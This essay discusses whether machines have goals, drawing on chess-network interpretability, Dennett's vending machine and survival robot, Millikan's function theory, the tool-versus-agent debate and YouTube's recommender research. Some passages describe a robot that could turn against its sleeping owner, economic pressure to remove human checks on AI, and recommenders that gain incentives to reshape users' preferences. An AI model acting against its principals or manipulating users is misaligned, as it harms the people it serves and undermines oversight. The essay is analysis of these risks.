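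The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the right move became much less probable, the replaced numbers must have mattered.

Replacing the numbers in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no special role in the puzzle, replacing the numbers for even the most important one in each position had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

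They also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Its strength is one of roughly 1.5 million numbers that control the flow of information between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero did at least as much damage as a fall from 50% to 18%. Finally, they trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. It identified the correct destination square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

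These experiments provide strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, but they don't show whether it compares different plans. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disturbing the square for the third move of one plan often made the network more likely to choose the other plan, as we would expect if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found fainter traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The results varied a lot with the type of position, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

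### When the network finds the win and plays something else

Even when the network finds the winning move by looking ahead, it doesn't always play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network ended up choosing another. In nearly half of these, the winning line ended in checkmate. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, but its last layers favoured safer play. Most of the winning lines involved sacrificing material, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead.

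The researchers then adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so caution was sometimes useful.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a more striking mistake by a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another move, a pawn capture, 35.8%. When the researchers altered the network's internal numbers as if a black rook were defending h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%, so the pawn's lack of protection had been raising it. When they suppressed the network's detection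 of a white pawn that was irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability rose to 90.6%. They traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence.

Lin and colleagues also checked their labels for parts of the network, as McDermott would have wanted. The label "own pawn" was correct every time. Another part was labelled as detecting checkmate threats from the opponent's queen, but such a threat was present in only 67% of the cases where that part was active, and it missed about 90% of these threats.

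In these positions, "it wants to win" predicts the network's moves poorly. "It wants to win but prefers to play safe" predicts them better, and the network's training may explain why. The network learned from games that Leela played against itself, with the search choosing the moves. Safe play presumably worked well in most of those games, and positions that call for a spectacular sacrifice were rare. Training therefore did little to distinguish playing safe from playing to win, just as thermostat makers had little reason to distinguish a warm room from a warm sensor.

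Yet the training method did not favour the mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles where the network had dropped the solution. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the correct move, and the network would have learned to imitate that result if such positions had come up in training. With enough search, the complete program also finds the winning moves during play. The goal of winning therefore describes the whole program better than it describes the network alone.

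This doesn't settle whether Leela wants to win in the representationalist's sense. The network estimates who will win, and that estimate is a plausible candidate for an inner state that represents winning. But when the researchers showed it the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of the puzzles with dropped solutions.

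### What the program does when someone lifts a piece

If someone takes a rook off the board during a game, a grandmaster will object, but Leela will just look for the best move with the pieces that remain. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position, so it can't distinguish a rook that someone removed from one that it lost in play. It will also do nothing to stop someone from cutting the power, even when it is one move from checkmate.

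Leela cannot protect its power supply, because it can only choose among legal chess moves. Training also gave it no reason to learn how, because it reinforced moves that the search favoured in simulated games, which never included stolen pieces or power cuts. Connecting Leela to a robot arm would let it move real pieces, but would not make it protect its power supply.

People who agree about everything a chess program does can still disagree about whether it wants to win, because they have different domains in mind. A domain is the range of situations in which the goal is supposed to predict behaviour. Some people point out that the program beats everyone who plays it, and others that it doesn't stop anyone from tipping over the board. For Leela, the domain is roughly legal chess positions in which it is Leela's turn and the computer is running. For the network without search, the domain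 should also exclude many positions that call for a sacrifice.

A chess program's goal is so narrow that we can predict almost nothing from it about how the program will behave outside chess, and Dennett called the rationality of such programs "pinched and artificial". We therefore have good reason to state the domain when we ascribe the goal, but the goal is still worth ascribing because it is the best guide to who will win the game. To predict what Leela will do when someone reaches for the plug, its owner should go back to the design stance and expect it to keep calculating its next move until the power goes off.

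## The vending machine in Panama: how selection for a use gives a device its purpose

To take the design stance toward a machine, people have to know what it is for. A chess program's purpose is obvious, but some machines' purposes change while everything else about them stays the same. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes one such machine, a vending machine that is moved from the United States to Panama.

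### A coin in the wrong country

An American soft-drink machine contains a device that tests coins and accepts quarters. Dennett called the device a "two-bitser", because "two bits" is American slang for a quarter. When a coin passes the test, the device enters a physical state that he labelled Q, which means roughly "someone has just put in a US quarter".

The device will mistakenly accept a slug, a worthless metal disc, if the slug is close enough to a quarter in weight, size and metal. An engineer could use physics to predict whether the device will accept a given slug or quarter, so physics alone doesn't make accepting the quarter correct and accepting the slug a mistake. Accepting a slug is an error only because the people who designed, bought and used the device wanted it to detect quarters. They may tolerate these errors, since no test is foolproof and a better one could cost more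 than the lost drinks.

Now suppose that someone ships the device to Panama. The country's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have their own design and lettering, but American mints made them from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. The device therefore works in Panama without any adjustment. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa was an error. Once a Panamanian owner is using the device to collect quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct and accepting a US quarter is an error. (US money is also legal tender in Panama, so a real owner might not mind, but the example only needs one who does.)

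The first quarter-balboa is a harder case. Suppose the device's counter still shows ten years' worth of US quarters when it accepts the coin. Has it correctly detected a quarter-balboa, or has it mistaken one for a US quarter? Dennett's answer depends on how the device got to Panama. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise there chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, the first acceptance is already correct, whatever the counter shows. If the device arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean "quarter-balboa" as soon as somebody notices that it accepts these coins and puts it to use.

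An engineer who took the device apart could not tell which of these had happened, because its coin test would be identical to that of a device built to order for the Panamanian government. The meaning of the accept state depends on what people selected the device to do, not on anything inside it.

### Why a broken can opener is still a can opener

Dennett's answer follows a theory of function that the philosopher Ruth Millikan published in 1984 and defended in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989). The theory covers hearts, mating displays and words as well as tools. The *selected function* of a part or device (Millikan's term is "proper function") is the effect for which people or nature kept it, such as pumping blood in the case of the heart.

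Roughly, she holds that a thing can get such a function in two ways. First, it may be a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and exist because they had it. A heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helped spread the genes that build hearts. Second, something that already has the function may produce the thing as a means of carrying it out. This covers inventions. The first can opener of a completely new kind is not a copy of anything, but its inventor made it to open cans.

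Millikan defines a thing's function by its history because things can fail at what they are for. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, and a can opener that won't open any can is defective. If a thing's function were only what it can do now, neither would be failing at anything. Resemblance doesn't give a thing a function either, since a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not a defective oar. A thing may even fail at its function most of the time. For example, most performances of a mating display might attract no mate.

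Millikan argues that we need history even if we define a thing's function as what it does under normal conditions, because we have to say which conditions are normal. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. If "normal" meant average for mice, then launching every mouse but one into outer space would make outer space normal, and the main disposition of the mouse left behind would be to explode. She concludes that normal conditions must be something like those in which the dispositions of earlier mice helped them survive.

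Functions can also change over time. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection shaped for flight, but they are not defective because they can't produce it. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, some philosophers consider only recent selection when deciding what something's function is. The coin tester in Panama fits this view well.

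### What is the frog trying to catch?

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies. If someone tosses a lead pellet past it, the frog will catch and swallow the pellet. Whether the signal from the frog's eye was mistaken depends on what the signal means. It was false if it means "fly" but true if it means "small, dark, moving thing". If we let it mean "fly or pellet or anything else that sets it off", it can never be false.

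Philosophers who look for the answer in the frog's evolutionary history disagree. Millikan thinks the signal means "frog food", because the tongue-flick helped earlier frogs only when it caught food. Karen Neander thinks it means "small, dark, moving thing", because selection can favour only responses an animal can make, and a frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misperceived it, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand has.

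Evolution makes such disputes likely because it often produces simple detectors. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve cells that respond to shapes with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that before there were church fronts and suspension bridges, almost the only things with that shape were other animals facing the viewer. The detector would then mean roughly "someone is looking at you". It gives false alarms, but these matter less to a fish than a fast warning that it might be about to be eaten.

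Dennett concludes that when the evidence supports two interpretations of a function equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that it is vague whether the frog's signal is about flies, nutrition or certain proteins, but argues that this vagueness doesn't spread to everything else the frog perceives. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, suggests accepting that one state can have several contents at once, but points out that this doesn't allow every possible content. Selection still rules out "lead pellet", for example, because pellets never fed any frog's ancestors.

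The same uncertainty affects the frog's goal. "It wants food" and "it wants small, dark, moving things" fit its ancestors' success equally well, because the two nearly always came together in their ponds. They give different predictions about a frog surrounded by pellets, so we choose between them by watching what the frog does.

### A robot for a sleeping owner

Dennett's next device has far more scope than a coin tester to act against its owner's wishes. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for more than 400 years, and the sleeper can't count on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if somebody decided to build a freeway through it. The sleeper therefore puts the capsule in a giant robot that can look for energy and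 move away from danger.

The robot's only purpose is to keep its owner alive. Because the owner can't wake up to give instructions, the robot has to work out its own intermediate goals. Other people's robots may be competing for the same fuel and water, so it also has to judge when an alliance is worth the risk. Some of its projects could last a century and turn out to be bad ideas. Another robot might talk it into abandoning its mission for a cause that leads to its own destruction. The robot got all its goals, directly or indirectly, from a person who wanted to survive, but it could end up killing that person.

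Dennett then pointed out that people are in the robot's position. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes help to build bodies that can react to a changing world more quickly than genes can. If the robot's goals are only borrowed from its owner, Dennett argued, human goals are borrowed too. Human goals can also diverge from their source. Many people decide not to have children, for example, even though they exist because their ancestors passed on genes.

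Unlike the robot's owner, genes do not plan or understand anything. They benefit from a design process that has no designer. Natural selection kept hearts because they pump blood, not because they beat in a pleasant rhythm, although nobody compared the two effects. Dennett welcomed this result because if every purpose had to come from an earlier purpose, the chain would never end. Here it ends in natural selection, which represents nothing.

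### Borrowed meaning and original meaning

Dennett wrote about the vending machine because of a remark by Jerry Fodor. In 1985 the two were discussing how a mental state can be wrong, and Dennett proposed starting with a machine that accepts a slug. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant, because the philosopher John Searle was right about artefacts. Searle held that a machine's states have only *derived* meaning, which they get from the people who use the machine, as the words on a shopping list do. He thought human thoughts have *original* meaning, which they don't get from anyone's use of them.

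Dennett tested this claim by imagining a person who is moved to a new environment, as the coin tester was. Jones, who knows what horses look like, is taken to a planet that has "schmorses" instead, a different species that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When he sees one, does he falsely believe that he is seeing a horse, or truly believe that he is seeing a schmorse? Those who believe in original meaning think there must be an answer, even if nobody can find it. Dennett thought there might be none, just as there is no hidden fact about the coin tester. His position implies that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean.

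Fred Dretske agreed that the functions engineers give a machine are borrowed, but thought a machine could acquire functions of its own by learning. Learning also seemed likely to help with cases like the frog's. A creature that detects food in only one way may be tracking either the food or the sign of it. But if a creature can keep learning new signs of the same food, no fixed list of signs will cover what it is tracking.

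Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between the learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and the time afterwards, when it can be mistaken. He questioned whether anything marks the end of learning. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its meaning within one lifetime, natural selection can do the same over the history of a species. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It has not learned to do this and surely doesn't know why it does it, but the behaviour plainly serves to get rid of competitors.

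Fodor's own proposal relied on an asymmetry. People sometimes mistake a cow for a horse and think "horse", but cows have this effect only because horses do, and not the other way round. Fodor concluded that the thought means "horse". Dennett asked how Fodor could know that it didn't mean "horse, or something that looks like one". To answer, Fodor would have to rely on introspection or on what the concept is for, and he was reluctant to use either.

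Both sides agree about the coin tester, but they disagree about whether something more is true of people and whether the robot really plans or only behaves as if it did. The robot's owner, if awake, would make the same predictions whichever side is right.

### A man made by lightning

If purposes come from history, something without a history should have none. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling an exact copy of him from molecules. This "Swampman" walks and talks as Davidson did, but has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On Millikan's account, Swampman's heart is not for pumping blood, his scratching an itch has no purpose, and his thoughts are not about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that, in an informal survey of like-minded philosophers, this was the most important reason they gave for rejecting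 such theories.

Millikan accepts the conclusion. She compares Swampman's heart with fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what the word "gold" means. In the real world, nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever appeared without a history of selection, so complexity is an excellent sign of purpose, but it isn't what gives a thing its purpose. Dennett was less interested in what to call such a creature. He wrote that if physicists found something that attracted iron without the internal alignment of ordinary magnets, they would have bigger worries than whether to call it a magnet. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, takes a middle position in which Swampman's states come to have content, but only through structures that persist for the right kind of causal reason.

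Swampman would have goals in the behavioural sense from the start. If he wanted tea and the first café was closed, he would try another. Millikan's account is compatible with this, but she asks what would justify an observer in expecting such behaviour to continue. Suppose the marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We should expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if we think somebody drew it as a map. Likewise, a few minutes of sensible behaviour is good evidence that a creature will keep behaving sensibly only if something has shaped it to do so.

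This is a good reason to care about the history of real systems, but it doesn't make history essential to having a goal. Anyone who knew that Swampman was an exact copy of Davidson could predict that he would act like Davidson, because the same physics applies to both.

### Does natural selection want anything?

Dennett often wrote about what "Mother Nature" had in mind, and he meant it as more than a figure of speech. Some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing when a predator approaches, to lure it away from their chicks. The bird doesn't understand deception, but there is a good reason for what it does. Dennett held that natural selection had "recognized" this reason, and that biologists need the intentional stance to see such patterns.

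Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, replies that an agent needs beliefs as well as desires, and that Mother Nature's beliefs would add nothing to the explanation. Suppose she "believes" that good eyesight helps a certain animal to reproduce. For this belief to be false, the animals with worse eyesight would have to keep having more offspring by luck, perhaps because lightning kept striking the others. That could happen to a handful of animals, but hardly to a large population over many generations. We can therefore always say that good eyesight spread because it was useful, without adding that Mother Nature thought it was.

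In small populations, slightly harmful traits sometimes spread by chance, but calling them Mother Nature's mistaken beliefs would not help anyone predict which ones will. Von Bülow's argument is therefore stronger than he suggests when he calls it persuasive but not compelling. He proposes a simpler "selection stance", in which an observer assumes only that a process keeps favouring some quality and whatever promotes it. The observer can still take the design stance or the intentional stance toward the resulting animals. Millikan also finds nothing in nature that resembles belief or inference, and treats the design stance as more basic than the intentional stance.

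If these theories are right, a process can give things purposes without having any itself. Buyers can give a product a purpose without agreeing on what they want from it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that training a language model is also selection of the kind these theories require.

### Being for something and pursuing it

A device can have a selected function without wanting anything in the behavioural sense, because its function depends on its past, while wanting depends on how it acts across different situations. The coin tester in Panama is for collecting quarter-balboas, but it does nothing to get one that a customer drops on the floor.

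A device or an animal can also pursue something other than what it is for. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind animals called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu detect red, and those that have it enjoy red so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. The purpose of their response to red is therefore to avoid snorf, but they would still hurry toward a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf.

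Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu's inner state means something like "fewer snorf this way". Even if she is right, an observer who relied on that meaning would expect the kimu to stay away from the flag. To predict that they will run toward it, the observer has to know that they seek out red. The observer can't learn this from the reason the mutation spread, which is only that seeking red led the kimu away from snorf on the hills where they evolved.

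The philosopher Nicholas Shea calls an outcome *stabilised* if selection, learning or its contribution to survival has helped to keep the system producing it. He calls it *robust* if the system produces it in response to different inputs and under different conditions. In nature the two usually go together, so a thing's history is a useful clue to its goals. For the kimu, avoiding snorf is stabilised, but it is robust only while the red things are on the hills.

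Dennett warned against relying too much on the record of what people wanted from a device. Someone may try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. The franchise holder who picked the coin tester may have been a fool. Dennett thought we can better predict what a device will be good for by studying what it can do than by studying what people once said about it.

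The same advice applies to what a device will pursue. The owner of the survival robot knows exactly what it is for, having paid for it. But to find out what it is pursuing, the owner would have to watch how it responds to an offer from another robot, and can't do so while asleep until 2401.

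## The route planner and the video feed: does competition turn tools into agents?

The owner of Dennett's robot was asleep, so the robot had to act alone. Most software users are awake, so they could ask a machine for advice and then act themselves. A route planner, for example, recommends a road, and the driver decides whether to take it.

### A map that only gives advice

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to argue that even very advanced AI need not want anything. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed a research group that worried about powerful machines with harmful goals. He thought the group had overlooked a difference between tools and agents. The relevant passage, reposted by a reader as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes each as a short set of instructions.

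| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Use the available data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user the calculation and the recommended action | Carry out the action |

Google Maps scores the possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because neither scoring routes nor displaying them involves an instruction to maximise anything in the world. He called it a "category error" to say that a program like this wants something. He thought nearly all software could run as a tool, including chess programs, which can list moves with their scores instead of playing them.

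Karnofsky was right that Maps doesn't want the driver to arrive. If the driver stops at a beach halfway, Maps does nothing to get the car moving again. But if the driver misses a turn, Maps finds a new route from wherever the car is, however often this happens. So in the behavioural sense, Maps could want to display a quick route to the chosen destination. Saying so isn't a category error, but it isn't much use, because "it displays the quickest route" is just as short and makes the same predictions.

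Karnofsky also noted that someone could fit a utility function to Maps, meaning a function that gives higher numbers to the outcomes Maps supposedly prefers. He dismissed this because a utility function can be fitted to any set of actions. McGregor and colleagues later proved something close to this.

### Taking the person out of the loop

The best-known reply is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern accepts that people can build tool AIs, but expects agents to replace those tools, partly for economic reasons. People rarely want advice for its own sake. Someone who asks for directions wants to get somewhere, and would often prefer a car that drove them there.

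Checking a machine's advice also takes time. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a person's checks take up a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up the rest can never make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast.

Suppose a trading program takes one second to choose a trade and its supervisor takes one second to approve it. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed of trading, and removing the supervisor would also double it. If engineers make the program ten times faster, each trade takes 1.1 seconds with the supervisor and 0.1 without, so removing the supervisor would make trading eleven times as fast. The faster the program gets, the more speed the owner gives up by keeping the supervisor.

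People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 mistakes by the human partners increasingly decided games, and some of these partners clicked on the wrong square.

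A systems administrator described the same progression in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The administrator would write a program to answer a question. Once it answered reliably, the administrator would let it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors, and the programs still caused surprises.

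The "want" in Gwern's title refers to this selection pressure. No route planner strives to become a self-driving car. If Gwern is right, owners will hand over control to their tools without the tools seeking it, presumably soonest where speed matters most and mistakes do little harm. He accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow this down, but thinks the pressure will remain.

### Choosing what to learn from

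Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own data can learn more from less of it. Suppose a program has to find which of 1,000 temperatures makes a thermostat switch. If it receives readings at random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand. If it chooses the temperatures, it can test the middle one, rule out half the range, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one.

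For harder tasks, random data may contain almost nothing to learn from. A record of a robot arm moving at random would include few or no successful grips of a cup. An arm that tries its best guess and adjusts can gradually improve. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that human games had never reached.

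Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match the tool wherever acting doesn't help. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

Many of the "actions" in Gwern's argument happen inside the computer, such as deciding which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep calculating, and which example to study next. A route planner could do all of this and still only display a route. Karnofsky suggested that if it needed more data from outside, it could recommend collecting them and explain why. The learning argument therefore gives developers good reason to build systems that make choices, but much less reason to build ones that pursue outcomes in the world. Gwern mostly needs the economic argument to explain why developers would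 build the second kind.

### Is Google Maps a secret agent?

In a footnote, Gwern questions whether Google Maps was ever a tool. He assumes that Google tests different versions on its users and keeps the ones that increase use. Drivers follow the routes, their phones report the resulting traffic, and the reports affect the next recommendations. Together, Maps and the business around it have actions, feedback and a reward (visits and advertising revenue). Gwern calls Maps a "secret agent" with a hidden reward, whatever its designers intended.

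The two descriptions lead to different predictions. A planner that scores routes only by driving time should always show the quickest one. A system tuned to increase use might show a slower route if that made people open the app more often, perhaps because the route was easier to follow. Gwern gives no example of Maps doing this, so the footnote is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

He has a stronger case that advice can change the world as much as action does. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning by one of two routes. Each route combines a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The northern route starts with its narrow road, and the southern route ends with its own. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, for a total of 65 minutes.

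An app then finds a shortcut that leads almost instantly from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the other. A driver who takes it replaces a 45-minute road with the second narrow one, which never takes more than 40 minutes. The app recommends the shortcut to everyone, so all 4,000 cars now use both narrow roads, and the journey takes 80 minutes. No driver can do better by ignoring the app, because either of the old routes would now take 85 minutes.

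Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox, and Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse navigation apps of causing it. An observer would have predicted the jam by assuming that the app wants each driver to arrive as soon as possible, but not by assuming that it wants traffic to flow smoothly.

### From predicting clicks to planning a session

The goal of a video feed has changed more often than that of a route planner. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, describes the changes in *On YouTube’s recommendation system* (2021). In 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity. It later used clicks to predict what each viewer would like, but a click only shows that a title looked promising. A tennis fan searching for Wimbledon highlights might click on video after video and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

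In 2012 YouTube therefore began to count how long people watched. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change. It later added surveys, because people sometimes regret what they stayed up watching. YouTube counts time as "valued watchtime" only when viewers give the video four or five stars. Few people answer the surveys, so a model predicts how everyone else would have answered.

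A recommender can predict all of these things one video at a time. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described a part of YouTube's system that takes later videos into account as well. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the choices that lead to a higher score, called the reward. The system adds up the rewards that follow each recommendation:

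R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the recommended video, r₁ is the reward from the next one, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how heavily later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the reward from the recommended video counts.

Suppose a viewer would either watch a comedy clip for ten minutes and leave, or watch the first part of a documentary for six minutes and later parts for another twenty. If the reward is minutes watched, a recommender with γ = 0 chooses the clip, because ten is more than six. With γ = 1 it chooses the documentary, because 26 is more than ten. At YouTube, Chen and colleagues added up rewards over four to ten hours.

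Chen and colleagues' system had to learn from records of what earlier recommenders had shown, which could give it the wrong goal. Their example has ten items worth one to ten points and an old recommender that chose the worst items most often. A learner that ignores this bias ends up choosing each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old recommender chose it. The best item then gets only about 4.5% of the recommendations, while the two in the middle get about 13.6% each. "It wants the most valuable item" would describe this learner poorly, because the old recommender's choices still partly determine its own. They corrected for the bias by giving more weight to choices that the old recommender had rarely made, and the learner then settled on the best item.

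On YouTube itself, the correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most heavily recommended videos. People watched 0.53% more videos, but their total viewing time did not change measurably. A further refinement, for recommending several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. These figures compare versions of the reinforcement learning system, so they don't show how much it improved on simple prediction. Gwern quotes a 2019 talk in which the lead author called the system YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years and explained that "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

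Leading users to a different state could mean introducing a tennis fan to jazz, or it could mean making people's tastes narrower and easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) warn that training over long periods gives a recommender a direct incentive to do the second. They want designers to estimate such changes before releasing a system. Meanwhile, researchers are still extending YouTube's method. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that corrects for a whole series of past choices instead of one.

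### Selection can look further ahead than the learner

Designers might try to remove a recommender's incentive to change users by rewarding it only for the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this can fail if another process selects among the recommenders.

In one experiment, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earned half a point more immediately, but it made the next score a full point lower. Always cooperating would average zero, while always defecting would average minus half a point. The researchers rewarded the learner only for its immediate score, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it did.

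They then trained many such learners side by side. At regular intervals they replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly varied the training settings. In large groups, the learners now often cooperated. The reward hadn't changed, and no learner's training took the future into account. But learners that happened to cooperate built up better scores, so the selection process copied them. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist, and they say the outer round of selection "revealed" this one.

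The next simulation was of a news feed, with a recommender judged by how accurately it predicted which articles people would click on. Showing someone an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw visited less often. A recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users.

With selection among 20 recommenders, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity to change users. The results show that selection can favour such changes without anyone asking for them, but not how much real feeds change people, because Krueger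 and colleagues built the possibility of changing users into the simulation.

The researchers also tried to remedy this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that if a learner acted to raise future scores, its successor would get the benefit. This mostly worked in the simple experiments but did not work well in the news feed.

Companies run a similar selection process when they test new versions of a product on some of their users. Chen and colleagues ran their tests for several days and paid most attention to viewing time. If engineers keep whichever version raises viewing time over a week, they are selecting for its effects on people during that week, even if each version learned only to predict the next click.

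### Who wants you to keep watching?

People at YouTube attribute the feed's goals sometimes to the algorithm and sometimes to the company. A YouTube help page says that "the algorithm has two goals": to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. But an employee quoted in Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work* said that in 2011 "what we optimized for was clicks and views". Another, quoted by Search Engine Journal, described YouTube as deciding what would make a particular viewer happy today.

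We can separate these candidates by how each responds to an obstacle. A model that ranks videos by predicted clicks will keep recommending misleading titles as long as people click on them, and it has no way to reject clicks as the wrong measure. It is also only one part of "the algorithm". The system that Chen and colleagues trained was one of many that suggested videos, and a separate model ranked all the suggestions.

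The company can change the measure. Anyone who thought in 2012 that YouTube wanted as many views as possible would have wrongly expected it to reverse a change that cost it a fifth of its views. The company also demotes some videos that viewers enjoy, such as those claiming that the Earth is flat. One reason Goodrow gave is that many advertisers avoid such videos. When the company demoted tabloid-style videos, it even served the ranking model's supposed goal better than the model did, as total viewing time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

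The feed's development loop is larger than the model but smaller than the company. Engineers build new versions, test them on viewers, keep the winners and train the next versions on the results. If viewers start to leave for a rival with shorter videos, last week's model will keep ranking videos as before, but the loop will produce and test alternatives until viewing recovers or the engineers run out of ideas. When engineers choose versions by viewing time, the claim that the feed wants people to keep watching fits this loop best. The loop pursues that outcome by many routes and despite obstacles, although it depends on people who could decide to stop.

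Whether to consider the model or the company depends on the prediction. An observer needs to know what the current model learned to predict in order to guess what a feed will show tonight, but knowing what the company rewards its engineers for is more helpful for guessing how the feed will change over the next two years.

People often engage with what they like, so it can be hard to tell whether a feed serves engagement or its users' wishes. Smitha Milli and colleagues separated the two in an audit of Twitter's feed, published in 2025. They compared the posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking with the most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. The ranking showed people more political posts that expressed anger or hostility to the other side, and people did not prefer the political posts it chose. We can therefore predict its choice of political posts better by assuming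 that it wants engagement than by assuming that it wants to show people what they like.

### The case for AI that doesn't act

Several researchers have doubted that useful AI has to consist of agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a future version of Google Translate, which might translate better than any human and still be only a translation program. Drexler thought such services could together do everything people might want from a single general agent, including developing new services.

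One can also reply to Gwern that people will build agents, but that agency isn't what makes them intelligent. A language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a huge, fixed collection of text. For the chatbots of 2022, this stage took almost all the computing, and a little further training turned the predictor into a chatbot. On this view, the predictor supplies the intelligence, and an agent is one of several things people can build with it. Companies have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, which weakens the argument, but their agents still start out as predictors.

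In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed that developers deliberately build AI without agency. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research or to check the actions of AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

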